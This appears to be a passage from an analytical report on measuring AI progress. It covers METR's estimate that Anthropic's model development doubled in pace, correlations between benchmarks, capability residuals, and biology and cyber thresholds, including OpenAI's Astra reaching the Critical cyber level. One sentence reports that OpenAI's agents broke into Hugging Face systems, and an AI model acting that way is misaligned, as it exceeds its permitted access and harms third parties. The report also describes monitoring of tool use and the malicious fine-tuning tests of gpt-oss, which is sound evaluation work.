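Epoch AI also found that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024, compared with 90% for ECI. The time horizon may understate the change. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human working time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. A model's horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to grow from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Many leading models had horizons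 between 2 and 30 minutes before reasoning training arrived, so the early trend probably looks steeper than the underlying progress was.

### A second speed-up at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, concludes that Anthropic has probably been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised by a speedup of around 1.3x or 3x.

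METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. METR says much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

The main public evidence on whether progress sped up comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that other companies may tune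 their models more closely to benchmarks.

The result also depends on whether unreleased models are included. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. That explanation is hard to defend once the internal models are added.

The data still fit a jump combined with a smaller change of pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and found that the trend afterward was 1.63 times as steep as before. Waiting ten weeks after an early version of Mythos, to give researchers time to benefit from using it, raised the figure to 1.69. The error bars are wide enough that dprkay doesn't rule out a single straight line.

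Model size could explain such a jump. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos costs about five times as much to use, which suggests it is about five times larger. A much larger model brings forward gains that would otherwise have come later, and the developer can't keep increasing size at that rate. Todd considered this explanation more plausible than a threefold rise in researchers' productivity, but wrote months before METR's assessment.

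METR guesses that AI doing research accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2, AI would have added 0.8 and other causes 0.2, so the pace without AI would be 1.2. METR calls this judgment substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

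Anthropic's own estimates had been slightly lower. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

In July, Thomas Kwa argued in one of METR's *Notes* that coding agents alone plausibly more than double individual researchers' productivity. He based this on standard economic assumptions and Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. A company's progress may speed up less than its coding, because experiments also take computing time. Hiring is another possible cause of faster progress. According to dprkay, two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned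 it, and one considered it the biggest factor.

### One doubling per developer

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, responds to METR's assessment by looking at each company separately. The slope of the overall ECI trend roughly doubled in 2024, but nostalgebraist finds that this came from OpenAI, whose models then led the field. The slope for Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025, so the leading edge of AI has not doubled its pace twice. On this account, large-scale reasoning training may have had the same effect at Anthropic as at OpenAI, but later.

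Epoch AI's ECI scores up to December 2025 allow a rough check.

| By the end of | OpenAI's best score | Anthropic's best score |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 128.3 (GPT-4o) | 130.0 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| December 2024 | 142.3 (o1) | 134.1 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October version) |
| June 2025 | 148.8 (o3-pro) | 143.1 (Claude Opus 4) |
| December 2025 | 152.0 (GPT-5.2) | 149.9 (Claude Opus 4.5) |

OpenAI and Anthropic advanced at different times. In the second half of 2024, OpenAI gained 14 points and Anthropic gained 4, but Anthropic gained more than OpenAI in both halves of 2025.

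The dates fit less well. Anthropic's largest step in this period, 7.5 points, came in February 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first model with extended thinking. METR's fast period began eight months later. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's best score rose by about 12.5 points a year, already well above the 8 points a year that Epoch AI found for the whole field before April 2024. The first use of reasoning training therefore can't explain the change in late 2025.

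Much more reinforcement learning might explain faster progress. nostalgebraist's argument concerns training at large scale, and Anthropic could have expanded its reinforcement learning long after first using it. METR's finding about computation doesn't rule this out, because a company can move computation from pretraining to reinforcement learning without making the total grow faster. Anthropic could also have improved the training problems.

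The new pace also seems faster than a delayed copy of OpenAI's speed-up would be. According to dprkay, AECI has risen by about 29 points a year in METR's fast period, while Ivanov cites an Epoch AI trend of 16.6 ECI points a year for the leading models overall. The two indices are not identical, but the gap between the rates is large. nostalgebraist attributes it to Anthropic already improving somewhat faster than OpenAI before either company's slope doubled.

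### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining progress has also sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analyzed the losses that OpenAI published for 13 models and found that the decline steepened in February 2026. Loss then fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast as before. The ratio ranges from about four to ten depending on how METR fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

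OpenAI measures this loss before reinforcement learning begins, so reasoning training can't lower it directly. Progress sped up in 2024 without a matching fall in loss. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, except in the larger GPT-4.5. Progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3.

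AI assistance is one possible cause of the faster fall, but gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as the result of two years of research. Once the company had solved its pretraining problems, it could apply the accumulated research and computing power it had not yet used. gw is not certain of this but considers it the default explanation. If it is right, the steep fall should end once OpenAI has caught up.

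Part of the bend could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That would distort the slow early trend, and so the ratio of seven, but could not explain a fall that began two years later. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the whole shape is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that it had little held-out text. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports a similar warning from Anthropic that differences in the training mix or test format can change the loss.

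The capability indices did not speed up at the same time, which is the bigger puzzle. Techkoll reports that METR found no matching break in ECI or in its own METR Capability Index, which appears in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Earlier data suggest the effect should have been large. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and AECI rose by 10 points. At that ratio, a fall of 0.156 a year would raise AECI by about 56 points a year, far more than even METR's estimate for Anthropic.

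In December, three METR researchers proposed that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Improving this skill can raise benchmark scores while loss stays flat, which may have happened from 2024 to 2025. If the skill improved more slowly in 2026 while pretraining improved faster, ECI could keep rising at a steady rate. METR presents this only as a hypothesis. Alternatively, dprkay suspects that indices like ECI tend to form straight lines because benchmark designers respond to new models and developers respond to benchmarks.

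OpenAI's loss can't directly explain a speed-up at Anthropic, which METR dates to four months earlier. Anthropic's own loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks the contrast is partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's had kept falling.

### Data that would separate the explanations

AI-assisted research, late reasoning training and better pretraining can all contribute to progress together, because AI can help researchers improve either stage of training. Which stage improved is therefore a separate question from how much of that improvement AI caused.

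To show which stage of training produced the speed-up, Anthropic would have to publish three figures for each model since early 2024: its pretraining loss, its AECI at a fixed amount of computation per answer, and the computation used for reinforcement learning. Kaplan has already released a loss curve. With the other figures, researchers could apply Ivanov's method to Anthropic's models from before and after October 2025 and compare how much AECI rose each year at a fixed loss. If that rate doubled, most of the speed-up came after pretraining, and a sharp rise in reinforcement-learning computation in late 2025 would support nostalgebraist's explanation. If the rate stayed the same while loss fell faster, better pretraining would be the more likely cause. METR saw much of this information, including metrics on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the computation used in each domain.

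Neither result would show how much AI contributed. To measure this, a company could randomly assign similar research projects to teams with current AI systems and teams with those from a year earlier, then compare how much each team improved a model with the same computing budget. Records of which training improvements began with AI, and when they entered a released model, would help connect faster projects with faster overall progress. The experiment would need to run long enough to include slow work such as pretraining research.

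Comparing companies takes less work. If AI assistance is the main cause of Anthropic's speedup, OpenAI should have sped up a second time in 2026, because its researchers also have capable agents. If the cause is reasoning training that reached Anthropic late, OpenAI should have kept roughly the pace it reached after 2024. ECI shows no break in early 2026, which weakly favours late reasoning training. The evidence is weak because ECI leaves out unreleased models, which strengthened METR's case for a speedup at Anthropic.

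Scores by domain would also help separate the effects of more reinforcement learning from those of better pretraining. More reinforcement learning should speed up progress mainly on the kinds of tasks that developers train on, unless it transfers widely. Better pretraining should also help on tasks that no developer has targeted. Lorica notes that much of METR's evidence involves tasks with clear answers, where the two effects are hardest to tell apart. A series of scores for Anthropic's models on WeirdML V2, or on private tests with similar restrictions, from 2024 to the end of 2026 would be more informative.

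## Correlations between benchmarks, and what a domain score adds

Domain scores can help distinguish between explanations of progress only if each score contains information that scores in other domains lack. Most of the information in these scores is shared across domains.

### How closely benchmarks agree

Epoch AI compared how 15 benchmarks rank models, choosing the benchmarks so that every pair shared at least five models. It sorted them into mathematics, coding, reasoning and a mixed category, then calculated Spearman's rank correlation for each pair. The correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order reverses the other. The median was 0.79 for pairs within a category and 0.68 for pairs across categories, so a model that ranks high in mathematics tends to rank high in coding too.

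These medians give a rough breakdown of the variance in benchmark scores. Suppose a model's score on any benchmark is the sum of three independent parts: general ability, skill in the domain, and a remainder specific to the test. Suppose also that each part accounts for the same share of the variance on every benchmark. Two benchmarks from different domains then have only general ability in common, so their correlation equals general ability's share of the variance, which is 68%. Two from the same domain also have domain skill in common, which adds 11%. Noise and the quirks of each test make up the other 21%. On these rough figures, differences in coding scores reflect general ability about six times as much as coding-specific skill.

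The general share is probably too high, because newer models beat older ones at nearly everything. A sample that spans several years will produce high correlations even if the benchmarks rank models of the same age differently. For example, three models might be released in each of four years, with each year's models scoring higher than all earlier ones on two benchmarks. If the benchmarks rank each year's three models in opposite orders, their rank correlation is −1 within each year but 0.89 across all twelve models.

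METR's time-horizon results cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Epoch AI thinks this long span helps explain why time horizons and FrontierMath correlate so well with other benchmarks, although current models do differ on them.

### General capability and "Claudiness"

Principal-component analysis finds the weighted sum of all the benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation among models as possible, then a second sum that captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captured about half the variance in the data behind ECI. Every benchmark had a positive weight, and the main weights were fairly even, from 0.19 to 0.30, so a high value on this component means better scores across the benchmarks.

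Epoch AI compared the size of each component with what random data of the same shape would produce. The second component was borderline, and the later ones looked like noise. The second component gave positive weights to agentic tasks, including The Agent Company (0.42), which simulates office work, and OSWorld (0.35), which tests computer use. It gave negative weights to video understanding (−0.35), the picture-based physics test VPCT (−0.28) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). The component is called "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values on it were all Claude models, while the five with the lowest were all OpenAI's.

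Reasoning training does not explain this split. The Claude group includes two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which lack extended thinking, and Claude Opus 4, which has it. The group at the other end includes GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini along with the reasoning models GPT-5 and o4-mini. The second component separates models by developer, so most of the effect of reasoning training on these benchmarks is presumably in the first component.

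Many of the scores in this analysis are estimates, because few models have scores on every benchmark. Epoch AI filled in each missing score using the model's five nearest neighbours, the models with the most similar scores on other benchmarks. This assumes that models with similar scores on some benchmarks have similar scores on the rest, so it may overstate the size of the first component.

Epoch AI describes two worlds in which one component would dominate benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so raising it improves all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. These are the extreme cases of transfer and of training in many domains, respectively, and benchmark scores would look much the same in both.

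Epoch AI takes the Claude profile as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, but this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the same pattern across most generations of Claude. The mathematics gap may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both scored within a point of their general index in mathematics.

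A more direct test would be to check whether scores on a benchmark of something unusual still follow the first component. Epoch AI notes that this is difficult because outsiders don't know what was in a model's training data, so they don't know what is unusual for it.

### The same analysis within one generation

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and repeated the analysis for each period. The table covers four older tests: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH and HumanEval.

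| Models released | Number of models | Average correlation | Variance in first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer links the decline to the arrival of specialized reasoning models, but cautions that four models are too few to confirm the link. They are too few even to suggest it, because four unrelated tests taken by four models would give a first component of roughly 60% by chance. The drop from 92% to 80% rests on more models, but it happened before o1 and so must have another cause. Pooling all the periods, including three models from before March 2023, hides the decline, because the first component then captures 93% of the variance.

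Krakauer also removed the effect of time. For each of five benchmarks (the four above and GPQA Diamond), he fitted a straight line of score against release date and analyzed how far each of 19 models lay above or below it. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, but the average correlation among the deviations was still 0.71, so models of the same age differ mainly in their general level. Some of that correlation probably comes from size, since a small model usually does worse at nearly everything than a large one released in the same month.

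Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores and found that the correlations turned mostly negative, with an average of −0.24. The arithmetic nearly guarantees this result, because a model's deviations from its own general level must sum to roughly zero, and five equally weighted quantities that sum to zero have an average correlation of −0.25. The negative average is therefore weak evidence for the specialization Krakauer sees beneath general ability. The individual pairs are more informative. MATH and GPQA Diamond stayed positively correlated, as did GSM8K and HumanEval, which suggests separate clusters for hard reasoning and routine execution.

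The general factor is still strong on newer tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75% of the variance across ten benchmarks, including AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench. The factor explains 89% of the variance on GPQA Diamond, 70% on Terminal Bench, which tests agents at a command line, and 59% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

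Researchers don't agree on how many factors there are. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two studies from 2023, one that found separate factors for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling and one that found a single general factor. The result depends on which models and tests a study includes, so the figures of 50%, 75% and 90% are not estimates of the same quantity.

### Removing the expected rise

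If a new model improves at everything, a higher score on a biology test is weak evidence of a gain specific to biology. Evaluators can correct for this by using a curve fitted to other models' results to predict the domain score from a capability index, then subtracting the prediction from the actual score. The difference is called the residual. Epoch AI publishes such curves, which give the expected score on each benchmark for a model with a given Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) score.

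In this invented example, an older model has an index value of 164 and a newer one has 174, the ECI that Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report for Claude Fable 5.2 in *The Epoch Brief*. The biology test has a difficulty of 169 and the cyber test 189. Scores on both tests follow the logistic formula with a slope of 0.1 per index point.

| Invented example | Biology test | Cyber test |
|---|---|---|
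| Older model, expected and actual score | 38% | 8% |
| Newer model, expected score | 62% | 18% |
| Newer model, actual score | 66% | 30% |
| Raw rise | 28 points | 22 points |
| Residual | +4 points | +12 points |
| Residual in index points | +1.6 | +6.5 |

The biology score rose more than the cyber score, but the index predicted nearly all of the biology rise and a smaller share of the cyber rise. Evaluators express a residual in index points by dividing the difference in log-odds between the actual and expected scores by the slope. On the cyber test, the newer model performs like a typical model with an index value of 180.5.

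Small residuals mean little because both the test scores and the index are uncertain. If each test had 100 questions, the newer model's scores would have standard errors of nearly 5 points, so the biology residual could easily be chance. Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro's index score was about 7 points wide. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and also found substantial measurement noise in the aggregate scores.

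The index should also exclude the test it predicts, because including it shrinks the gap between the predicted and actual scores. Epoch AI makes a similar comparison with its indices for single domains. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160. Because the mathematics benchmarks also count towards the general index, the 5-point gap understates how unusual the model is. The general index contained almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, however, so Epoch AI added 34 to build a cyber index. SecureBio, an organization that works to prevent biological threats, now publishes a Bio Capabilities Index based on the ECI method.

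Evaluators can instead compare a domain index with its own past trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) did this and placed Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend in cybersecurity. That figure includes any lead the model had across all domains, so it does not isolate a lead specific to cybersecurity.

A whole-test residual can also miss a change in particular questions. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee et al., 2026) applied item response theory to biology benchmarks that cover knowledge useful for both research and weapons. It found that many tasks no longer distinguished between models, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risk. If most of a test is too easy to show improvement, a large gain on the dangerous part may barely raise the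 average score.

### From "safetywashing" to partial correlations

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, applied this kind of check to AI safety benchmarks. They worried that developers could present ordinary capability gains as safety progress. For 26 chat models, they calculated a capabilities score from the first principal component of 12 standard benchmarks, which captured 71% of the variance. They then measured the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark.

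About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. The correlation was 81% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college-entrance exams that measure much the same thing. Most of the bias tests had low correlations. More capable models did slightly worse on tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards).

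WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, is the most relevant benchmark for dangerous capabilities. Ren and colleagues reversed its scores so that higher meant safer, and found correlations with general capability of −87.5% for biology, −81% for chemistry and −86% for cybersecurity. Hazardous knowledge was therefore rising almost in step with general capability before reasoning training began. Squaring the biology correlation shows that the two rankings share about 77% of their variance, and the other 23% reflects noise and anything specific to biology. The sample ranged from a model with half a billion parameters to the far larger Mixtral 8x22B, which inflates the correlation because larger models tend to have both more capability and more hazardous knowledge.

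Ren and colleagues recommended that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. They preferred tests that exclude capability by design, because researchers tend to stop correcting for it. For example, early studies of how well image classifiers handle corrupted pictures used metrics that controlled for capability, but later studies gradually stopped using them. The residual method depends on researchers continuing to correct for capability.

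In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) made the correction for agent-safety benchmarks. They ran four such benchmarks on up to 22 models and combined MMLU and GPQA into a score for general knowledge. To compare a safety benchmark with another outcome, they used a partial correlation, which removes from both rankings the part that the knowledge score predicts and correlates the residuals.

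Knowledge had a correlation of 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks. After the study controlled for knowledge, none of the three safety benchmarks with enough data correlated detectably with that success. But the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more, so a moderate link may exist. The study measured knowledge with MMLU and GPQA, which don't test skill with tools, so the correction may not have removed all the effects of general ability.

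Wang and colleagues' results show that correlations from small samples can be unreliable. Among their first seven models, those that were better at recognizing harmless behaviour by agents also seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64 between the two safety scores. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Some pairs of benchmarks in Epoch AI's study may share as few as five models, although a median over many pairs is steadier than the correlation for any single pair.

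Across the 18 models, the median correlation between benchmarks was only 0.22, and principal-component analysis found no factor larger than chance would produce. The strong general factor seen in capability tests therefore doesn't appear in every collection of AI benchmarks.

### What a residual can hide

Safety decisions usually depend on how much dangerous ability a model has, whatever the cause. Suppose the developer in the invented example had set its dangerous-capability threshold at 60% on the biology test. The newer model would cross it with 66%, even though that score is only 4 points above what the index predicted. Judged by that residual alone, the model would look ordinary. The residual helps show whether something specific to biology, such as new training data, affected the score, but the developer has to use the raw score to decide whether the model needs stronger safeguards.

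The index is also an imperfect reference because it leans towards mathematics and programming. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers can optimize for benchmarks, which leads ECI to overestimate some models. If this accounted for five of the newer model's ten points in the invented example, its general ability would correspond to an index value of 169, its expected biology score would be 50%, and the residual would be 16 points instead of 4. Heavy training on mathematics and code can therefore make a real jump in biology look routine.

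Gregory Lewis objects to treating the steps of a capability scale as equal. ECI's steps depend on the assumption that the curve linking ability to score differs between benchmarks only in position and steepness. Lewis doubts this assumption, and without it the scores determine little more than the order of the models.

He finds the same problem in METR's time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours and Claude Opus 4.5 about 5. If hours measured capability directly, the step between these two consecutive releases would be larger than all the progress before it.

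Lewis also questions the speed-up of 2024. Many new benchmarks appeared that year, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and those released since then separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. An index that shifts towards the strengths of reasoning models will rise faster when those models are released. METR's longer tasks may also separate models more sharply than its shortest ones, which would steepen the time-horizon trend at about the same time. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, but if he is right, the agreement between ECI and the time horizon is weaker evidence of a speed-up than it seems.

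This criticism doesn't apply to residuals in percentage points. If someone stretches the index without changing the order of the models, the fitted curve stretches with it, and each model's expected score stays the same. The conversion to index points does change, so it isn't meaningful to say that the cyber surprise in the invented example is four times as large as the one in biology.

The prediction is most reliable when several other models have similar index values, because evaluators can then compare domain scores directly. A record-setting model has no comparable models, so its expected score comes from extending the curve past the data. That extension depends on the assumption that Lewis rejects. Evaluators can check the prediction only after other developers' models have reached the same level.

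## Tests of biology, cyber and AI research ability, and their baselines

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If reasoning training transfers widely, models should have become more capable in all these areas as they improved at mathematics and code. Scores rose in biology, cybersecurity and AI research, but at different times and by different amounts. The scores are also getting harder to interpret, because models now outperform many of the experts and older models that evaluators used as baselines.

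### Biology scores up to December 2026

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) asks difficult questions drawn from research and laboratory work. The baseline for experts with PhD-level training is 21.6%. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows model scores rising from late 2023, when no reasoning models existed, to late 2026. The test's creators reported in April 2025 that o3 scored 43.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on November 17, 2026, scored about 61%.

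Reasoning training can't explain all of this rise. By 2024, Ren and colleagues had found that scores on a test of hazardous biology knowledge had a strong positive correlation with general capability among models without reasoning training.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored only about three points above GPT-6 Astra. That gain is no larger than the spread among four variants of GPT-6.2 Astra with different safeguards, which scored between about 59% and 62%. It is also close to OpenAI's average pace since o3. OpenAI's score rose by about 17 points in the 19 months from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, or roughly two points every 11 weeks. OpenAI had not yet released GPT-6 Astra on September 1, so the last two releases were at most 11 weeks apart.

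On other biology tests, GPT-6.2 Astra improved modestly on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test but scored lower on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and on World-Class Biology, which covers highly specialized knowledge. SecureBio describes these as mixed changes rather than a distinct step change in biological capabilities. A small general improvement combined with noise could produce this pattern, whereas a large gain specific to biology would probably have raised most of the scores.

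The model also scored about 61% on VCT-v2, a version of the virology test that is harder to solve by shortcuts, so shortcuts probably explain little of its score on the original.

SecureBio leaves refused questions out of these scores, which can change a score even when ability stays the same. Suppose a model could answer 58 of 100 questions correctly but refuses ten hard ones, three of which it would have got right. Its score rises from 58% to 61% (55 of 90). The similar scores of the four variants suggest that refusals had little effect here. But the scores measure what the model can answer, not how much help someone could get from the released product with its safeguards on.

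GPT-6.2 Astra also did well on ReproBAIT, in which an agent reads scientific papers and tries to rebuild the biological AI tools they describe. A variant without biological safeguards scored from 77.9% to 106.6% across the tasks, exceeding the published baselines on some of them. The tasks are software work on a biological subject, so programming practice could raise the score without any new knowledge of biology.

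### How Astra reached the Critical cyber threshold

Cybersecurity changed more abruptly. OpenAI's framework has a High threshold and a Critical threshold above it. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

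On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, which it later released as GPT-6 Astra, met this definition. Tests over the previous few days had shown significant advances in agentic coding and cybersecurity. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that further tests had established that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model to do so. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working exploits, so the test can't measure further improvement. OpenAI was also concerned about contamination, meaning the model may have seen relevant material during training.

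OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws in one piece of software, all disclosed more recently. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer output tokens. It also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported. With only 20 problems, a success rate has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points, so the test can only show large gaps between models.

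For the third kind of evidence, experts directed Astra at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working exploits. This evidence is the closest to the threshold's wording, but the definition refers to "many" real-world critical systems, and OpenAI's public account describes only these two. OpenAI had to judge whether the ability would extend to others. It did not publish a score that would automatically count as Critical.

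The benchmark results are for Astra with the access OpenAI gives approved cybersecurity defenders, not for the default product. That is the right choice for measuring what the model can do, but the results are weaker evidence of what an ordinary user can make it do.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, partly because of the early evidence about Astra and partly because of a separate incident in which its agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. It estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much computation as the activity being monitored.

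Astra clearly improved at both coding and cybersecurity, but the cause is less clear. Exploiting a flaw involves reading code, running programs and reacting to errors, which an agent also practises in ordinary software work. In the experiments on smaller agents, skills carried over best when the new task called for the same actions. But a developer can also train on cybersecurity directly, because a program can check whether an exploit works. Astra improved at less closely related work too. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, promotes its documents, spreadsheets and visual design. Outsiders can't tell how much each improvement contributed to the others.

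### Why biology and cyber reached thresholds at different times

Biology came close to a threshold first.

| Date | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI releases o3, below High | o3 is also below High |
| June 2025 | OpenAI's models approach High | – |
| Later in 2025 | OpenAI adds safeguards to ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | – |
| February 2026 | – | OpenAI releases its first model treated as High |
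| August 7, 2026 | – | OpenAI cannot rule out Critical for Astra |
| September 1, 2026 | – | Astra meets Critical |

Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* describes similar decisions by other companies in 2025. Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus with stronger protections because of its improved capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind did the same with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think because of its technical knowledge in those fields. OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent would help someone create a biological weapon.

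These dates partly reflect the limits of the tests. A company that adds safeguards because it can't rule out a danger may do so well before the danger is real. The August announcement about Astra was a decision of this kind. By September, OpenAI had positive evidence that the model met the definition.

Biology and cyber ability may also depend on different parts of training. The biology concerns of 2025 were largely about knowledge. Models pick this up from text in pretraining, and reasoning training helps them use it. Finding and exploiting software flaws takes a long series of actions, which models became good at later. If so, a single rise in general ability could take a model past the biology threshold months before the cyber threshold.

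High in biology and High in cybersecurity do not represent the same level of ability. If OpenAI had set its biology threshold higher, or its cyber threshold lower, models might have reached High in cybersecurity first. The dates therefore can't show which domain improved faster. Nobody has measured the distance between High and Critical in cybersecurity either, so the move from one to the other in about seven months doesn't show how much cyber ability grew.

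### The gpt-oss experiment

OpenAI's experiment with its open-weight gpt-oss models compares general ability and training in one domain more directly. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous someone could make it. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, which OpenAI published in August 2025, calls retraining a model to make it dangerous "malicious fine-tuning".

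For biology, the researchers collected tasks related to creating threats and used reinforcement learning to train the model on them with web browser access. For cybersecurity, they trained it in a coding environment on capture-the-flag challenges, which require breaking into a practice system. They then compared the resulting models with others on tests of dangerous capabilities.

Even after this training, gpt-oss performed worse than o3, which was below OpenAI's High threshold in both domains. gpt-oss may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

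The experiment suggests that targeted reinforcement learning could not make up for a large difference in general ability. If o3 led gpt-oss by ten points on some scale of biological ability and the training added six, the trained model would still be four points behind, even though the training had worked well. The comparison with o3 therefore puts an upper bound on gpt-oss's final ability but doesn't measure how much the training helped.

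The comparison also doesn't show that o3's lead came from transfer. The two models, o3 and gpt-oss, differ in pretraining and every later stage, and o3's training may have included biology and cybersecurity tasks too. The choice of training tasks could also have limited gpt-oss. When Xi and colleagues trained agents in one simulated environment, the agents improved far less in others. If capture-the-flag puzzles differ much from the cyber tests, most of what gpt-oss learned may not have helped on those tests.

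The experiment implies that a model well below the frontier in general ability probably needs less scrutiny from evaluators, even if outsiders might retrain it. This conclusion doesn't extend to a strong general model, because targeted training would add to an ability that is already high. A developer can find out how much it would add only by retraining its own best model in the same way.

### METR's update on AI research ability

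The tests most relevant to automated AI research also show fast growth in capabilities. The title of METR's latest results, published by Kinniment and colleagues on November 20, 2026, describes capabilities as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

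METR's earlier estimates show how much the doubling time depends on the tasks and the period.

| Period | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
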